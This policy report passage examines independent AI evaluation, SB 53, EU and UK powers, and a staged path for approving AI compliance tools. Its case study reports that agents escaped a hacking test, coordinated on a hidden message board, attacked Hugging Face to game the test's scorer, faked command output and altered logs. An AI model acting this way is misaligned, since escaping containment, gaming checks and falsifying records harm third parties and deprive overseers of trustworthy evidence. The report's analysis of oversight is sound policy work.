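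Better access does not guarantee better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. An evaluator could work at the company with a copy of the model and still produce nothing a regulator can use, for example by running no test that could have shown the model to be dangerous. To be useful under the pathogen law, the evaluator's results would have to support or refute a claim in the company's safety case. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) give another reason not to rely on access alone. The companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the evaluations, and the same results serve as marketing and as arguments about whether to regulate.

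### What METR could and could not learn at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how terms of access shape what the public learns. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

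METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports findings that outsiders could not have established from public information. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a hidden message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The report concludes that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

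The work also improved because the investigators could complain. OpenAI first gave them two days, but after their early reports pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

OpenAI nevertheless set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates in scope, which excluded unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

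OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

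METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. In comments on a LessWrong forum post about the report, some readers argued that nobody should call it independent when OpenAI could redact it and withhold future access. Others replied that it was still much better than having only the company's account.

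Both points are fair. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, because the investigators read original records and published their methods and limits. It provides no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards now work, which is what a regulator would most need to know. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out plans for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but METR had no mandate to check them.

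American aviation handles this conflict differently. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate, can compel companies to hand over records, and writes the report itself. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies technical help but cannot veto the findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. No US law yet assigns AI incident investigations to a body like the safety board.

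METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. These were small, easily noticed experiments, and the agents failed to alter the original source of the transcripts, but they did change some other logs. A law that requires companies to keep logs should therefore require them to store the logs where the agents can't write. The investigators also had to use AI systems to read so much text, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a small part in the attack. In one case, an AI reader's summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no sign of deliberate distortion, but a regulator should want a model from an unrelated family to read the transcripts and people to check a random sample.

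### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will answer their questions. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

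The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with them. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Public information doesn't show who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable policy while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to give evaluators unwelcome facts. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help both sides. An evaluator's contract could also require the company to give the regulator its reasons if it disciplines an employee over contact with that evaluator.

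### Laws that make companies produce evidence

California has gone furthest among American states in requiring this kind of evidence. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models above a computing threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company has to:

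- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

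The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not require this for every redaction.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, reviewed the law a year after it passed for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They describe it as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check what they claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the review also finds that California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. (Two contributors have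 since moved to AI companies, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, and the report discloses this.)

The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the second problem. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A company could therefore argue that even an attack by 700 agents on another company fell outside the duty to report. A definition that covered any serious unauthorised access by a model, whether or not it caused harm, would give the state earlier warning.

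SB 53 also leaves verification incomplete. A company has to disclose how it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so the protection would not clearly cover an employee who reported a danger to an evaluator such as METR.

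The public has little basis yet for judging whether the reporting works. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised incident information until 2027, and most of what people can read before then comes from the companies.

The EU has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. These powers address refusals better than the code of practice, which relies on the word "appropriate", but the Commission still needs staff who know what to ask for.

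The British government set up the AI Security Institute without giving it legal power to demand access to models, so its early tests depended on companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons business committee, addresses model access, independent verification and evidence before release. The committee can't make law, and the government can reject its recommendations.

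American agencies may not need new statutes to evaluate AI systems on a continuing basis. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and government purchasing already give agencies that authority. An agency could start with the compliance software it buys for its own use, by requiring in the contract that the vendor supply test data and allow outside tests. That would produce evidence about the tools before any company's legal position depended on them. The work would still require staff, and the fall in federal evidence staff since January 2025 has affected all 24 main agencies.

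### A staged path for approving a compliance tool

No existing scheme takes an AI compliance tool from first trial to full legal effect. The path in the table combines steps that regulators already use separately for banks, taxes, and products such as medicines. Whether the tool moves to the next stage depends on the evidence from the current one, and the regulator should set the exact limits before each stage begins.

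| Stage | What the regulator learns | What should stop adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in a regulatory sandbox | Whether the tool works on real models and files, and what it costs | It misses planted violations that a competent examiner finds, or the vendor refuses the access needed to test it |
| Running beside human review without legal effect | Where the tool and the examiners disagree, and who is right | It misses more violations than the examiners do, or misses a serious kind altogether |
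| Provisional approval | Whether companies change their behaviour once a pass has value | Companies or outside testers can reliably get known violations passed |
| Random re-audits | How often the tool is wrong in ordinary use | Wrong passes exceed the limit |
| Incident reports | Failures that nobody thought to test for | The vendor conceals a serious failure or cannot correct it |
| Expiry unless renewed | Whether the old evidence still holds | The tool can't repeat its results on current models |

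A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some relief from penalties. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for damage to others. A sandbox can find obvious failures cheaply. It can't supply an error rate, because the participants are volunteers and few have a reason to cheat. Under the AI Act, the regulator can publish its final report on a project only if the company agrees, so failures may stay hidden. For compliance tools, the regulator should make publication a condition of entry.

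Banks have been through the second stage. When American regulators let the largest banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, each bank first had to run the new method beside the old one for at least four consecutive quarters, while the old method still set the legal requirement. A compliance tool could run beside human examiners in the same way.

Suppose the tool and the examiners both review 400 risk assessments and disagree on 30. A panel of experts finds the tool wrong in 12 of these cases and the examiners wrong in 18. That split could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that the tool is better. It also doesn't measure the mistakes that both made. If the panel checks 100 of the cases where they agreed and finds no errors, shared mistakes could still affect up to about 3% of all the cases where they agreed.

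Germany approves some health apps provisionally. An app that meets basic safety and data-protection requirements can enter the official list for a year while its maker collects evidence that it benefits patients, and public health insurers pay for it in the meantime. If the evidence falls short, the app comes off the list. The American bank rules also limited how far a bank's capital requirement could drop once its own model was approved. In the first year, the requirement could not fall below 95% of what the old rules would have demanded, and this floor then fell in steps.

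A compliance tool's legal effect could also grow in steps. During provisional approval, a pass might bring fewer routine inspections but no protection from liability. Companies first gain from fooling the tool at this stage, so the regulator should pay outside teams to try to fool it too. If the share of companies that pass rises suddenly but results on independent checks don't improve, the regulator would have a reason to suspend the approval.

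Re-audits have to be random, because inspections that follow complaints will rarely find a company that the tool wrongly passed. The US tax authority examines a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, which it couldn't learn from audits of suspicious returns alone. Random re-audits are affordable for duties that an expert can check by reading, even though detecting a 1% error rate takes a sample of about 300. They wouldn't be enough for the pathogen law, because dangerous biological abilities are too rare and too expensive to confirm. The regulator would also need to submit models with planted abilities under the names of cooperating companies.

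Incident reporting works best when it includes failures that haven't yet caused harm. American makers of medical devices have to report certain malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred, even if nobody was hurt the first time. A vendor should likewise report any serious wrong pass within days, and the regulator should tell every company that uses the tool. Vendors and users who report promptly need protection, or they will have a reason not to look for mistakes.

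The last step reverses the usual burden by making approval expire unless the vendor proves again that the tool works. Under the AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for other high-risk systems. That is too long for a tool that examines rapidly changing models. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions a year and a new kind of model raises its error rate from 1% to 5% just after approval. If nothing else exposes the problem, a four-year approval allows about 160 extra mistakes, and a one-year approval about 40. Approval should also lapse if the vendor changes the tool's own underlying model without repeating the tests.

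The study of pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that, to keep test results independent, the regulator should choose the testers and pay them from a common fund. Vendors could finance this fund through a fee. The testers should be free to publish everything except details that would help someone build a weapon or cheat the tool, and vendors should not be able to veto their conclusions.

A six-month sandbox trial, a year alongside human review and a year of provisional approval add up to two and a half years, during which the models will change several times. Vendors will object that this is too long, but companies can use the tool from the start and have to wait only for its legal benefits. The regulator can shorten later rounds by keeping its secret test cases and expert panel in place for the next version or vendor.

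An automatability trigger needs a different arrangement, because the pathogen law might never take effect if a tool had to complete every stage first. Until the law applies, companies have little reason to game the tool, and the regulator has few real verdicts to re-audit. The Secretary of Commerce could instead bring the law into force once a tool had performed well alongside human examiners, and withhold any safe harbour until the tool had passed the later stages. A fixed deadline, like the one in the EU's Digital Omnibus, would keep a shortage of good tools from postponing the law indefinitely.
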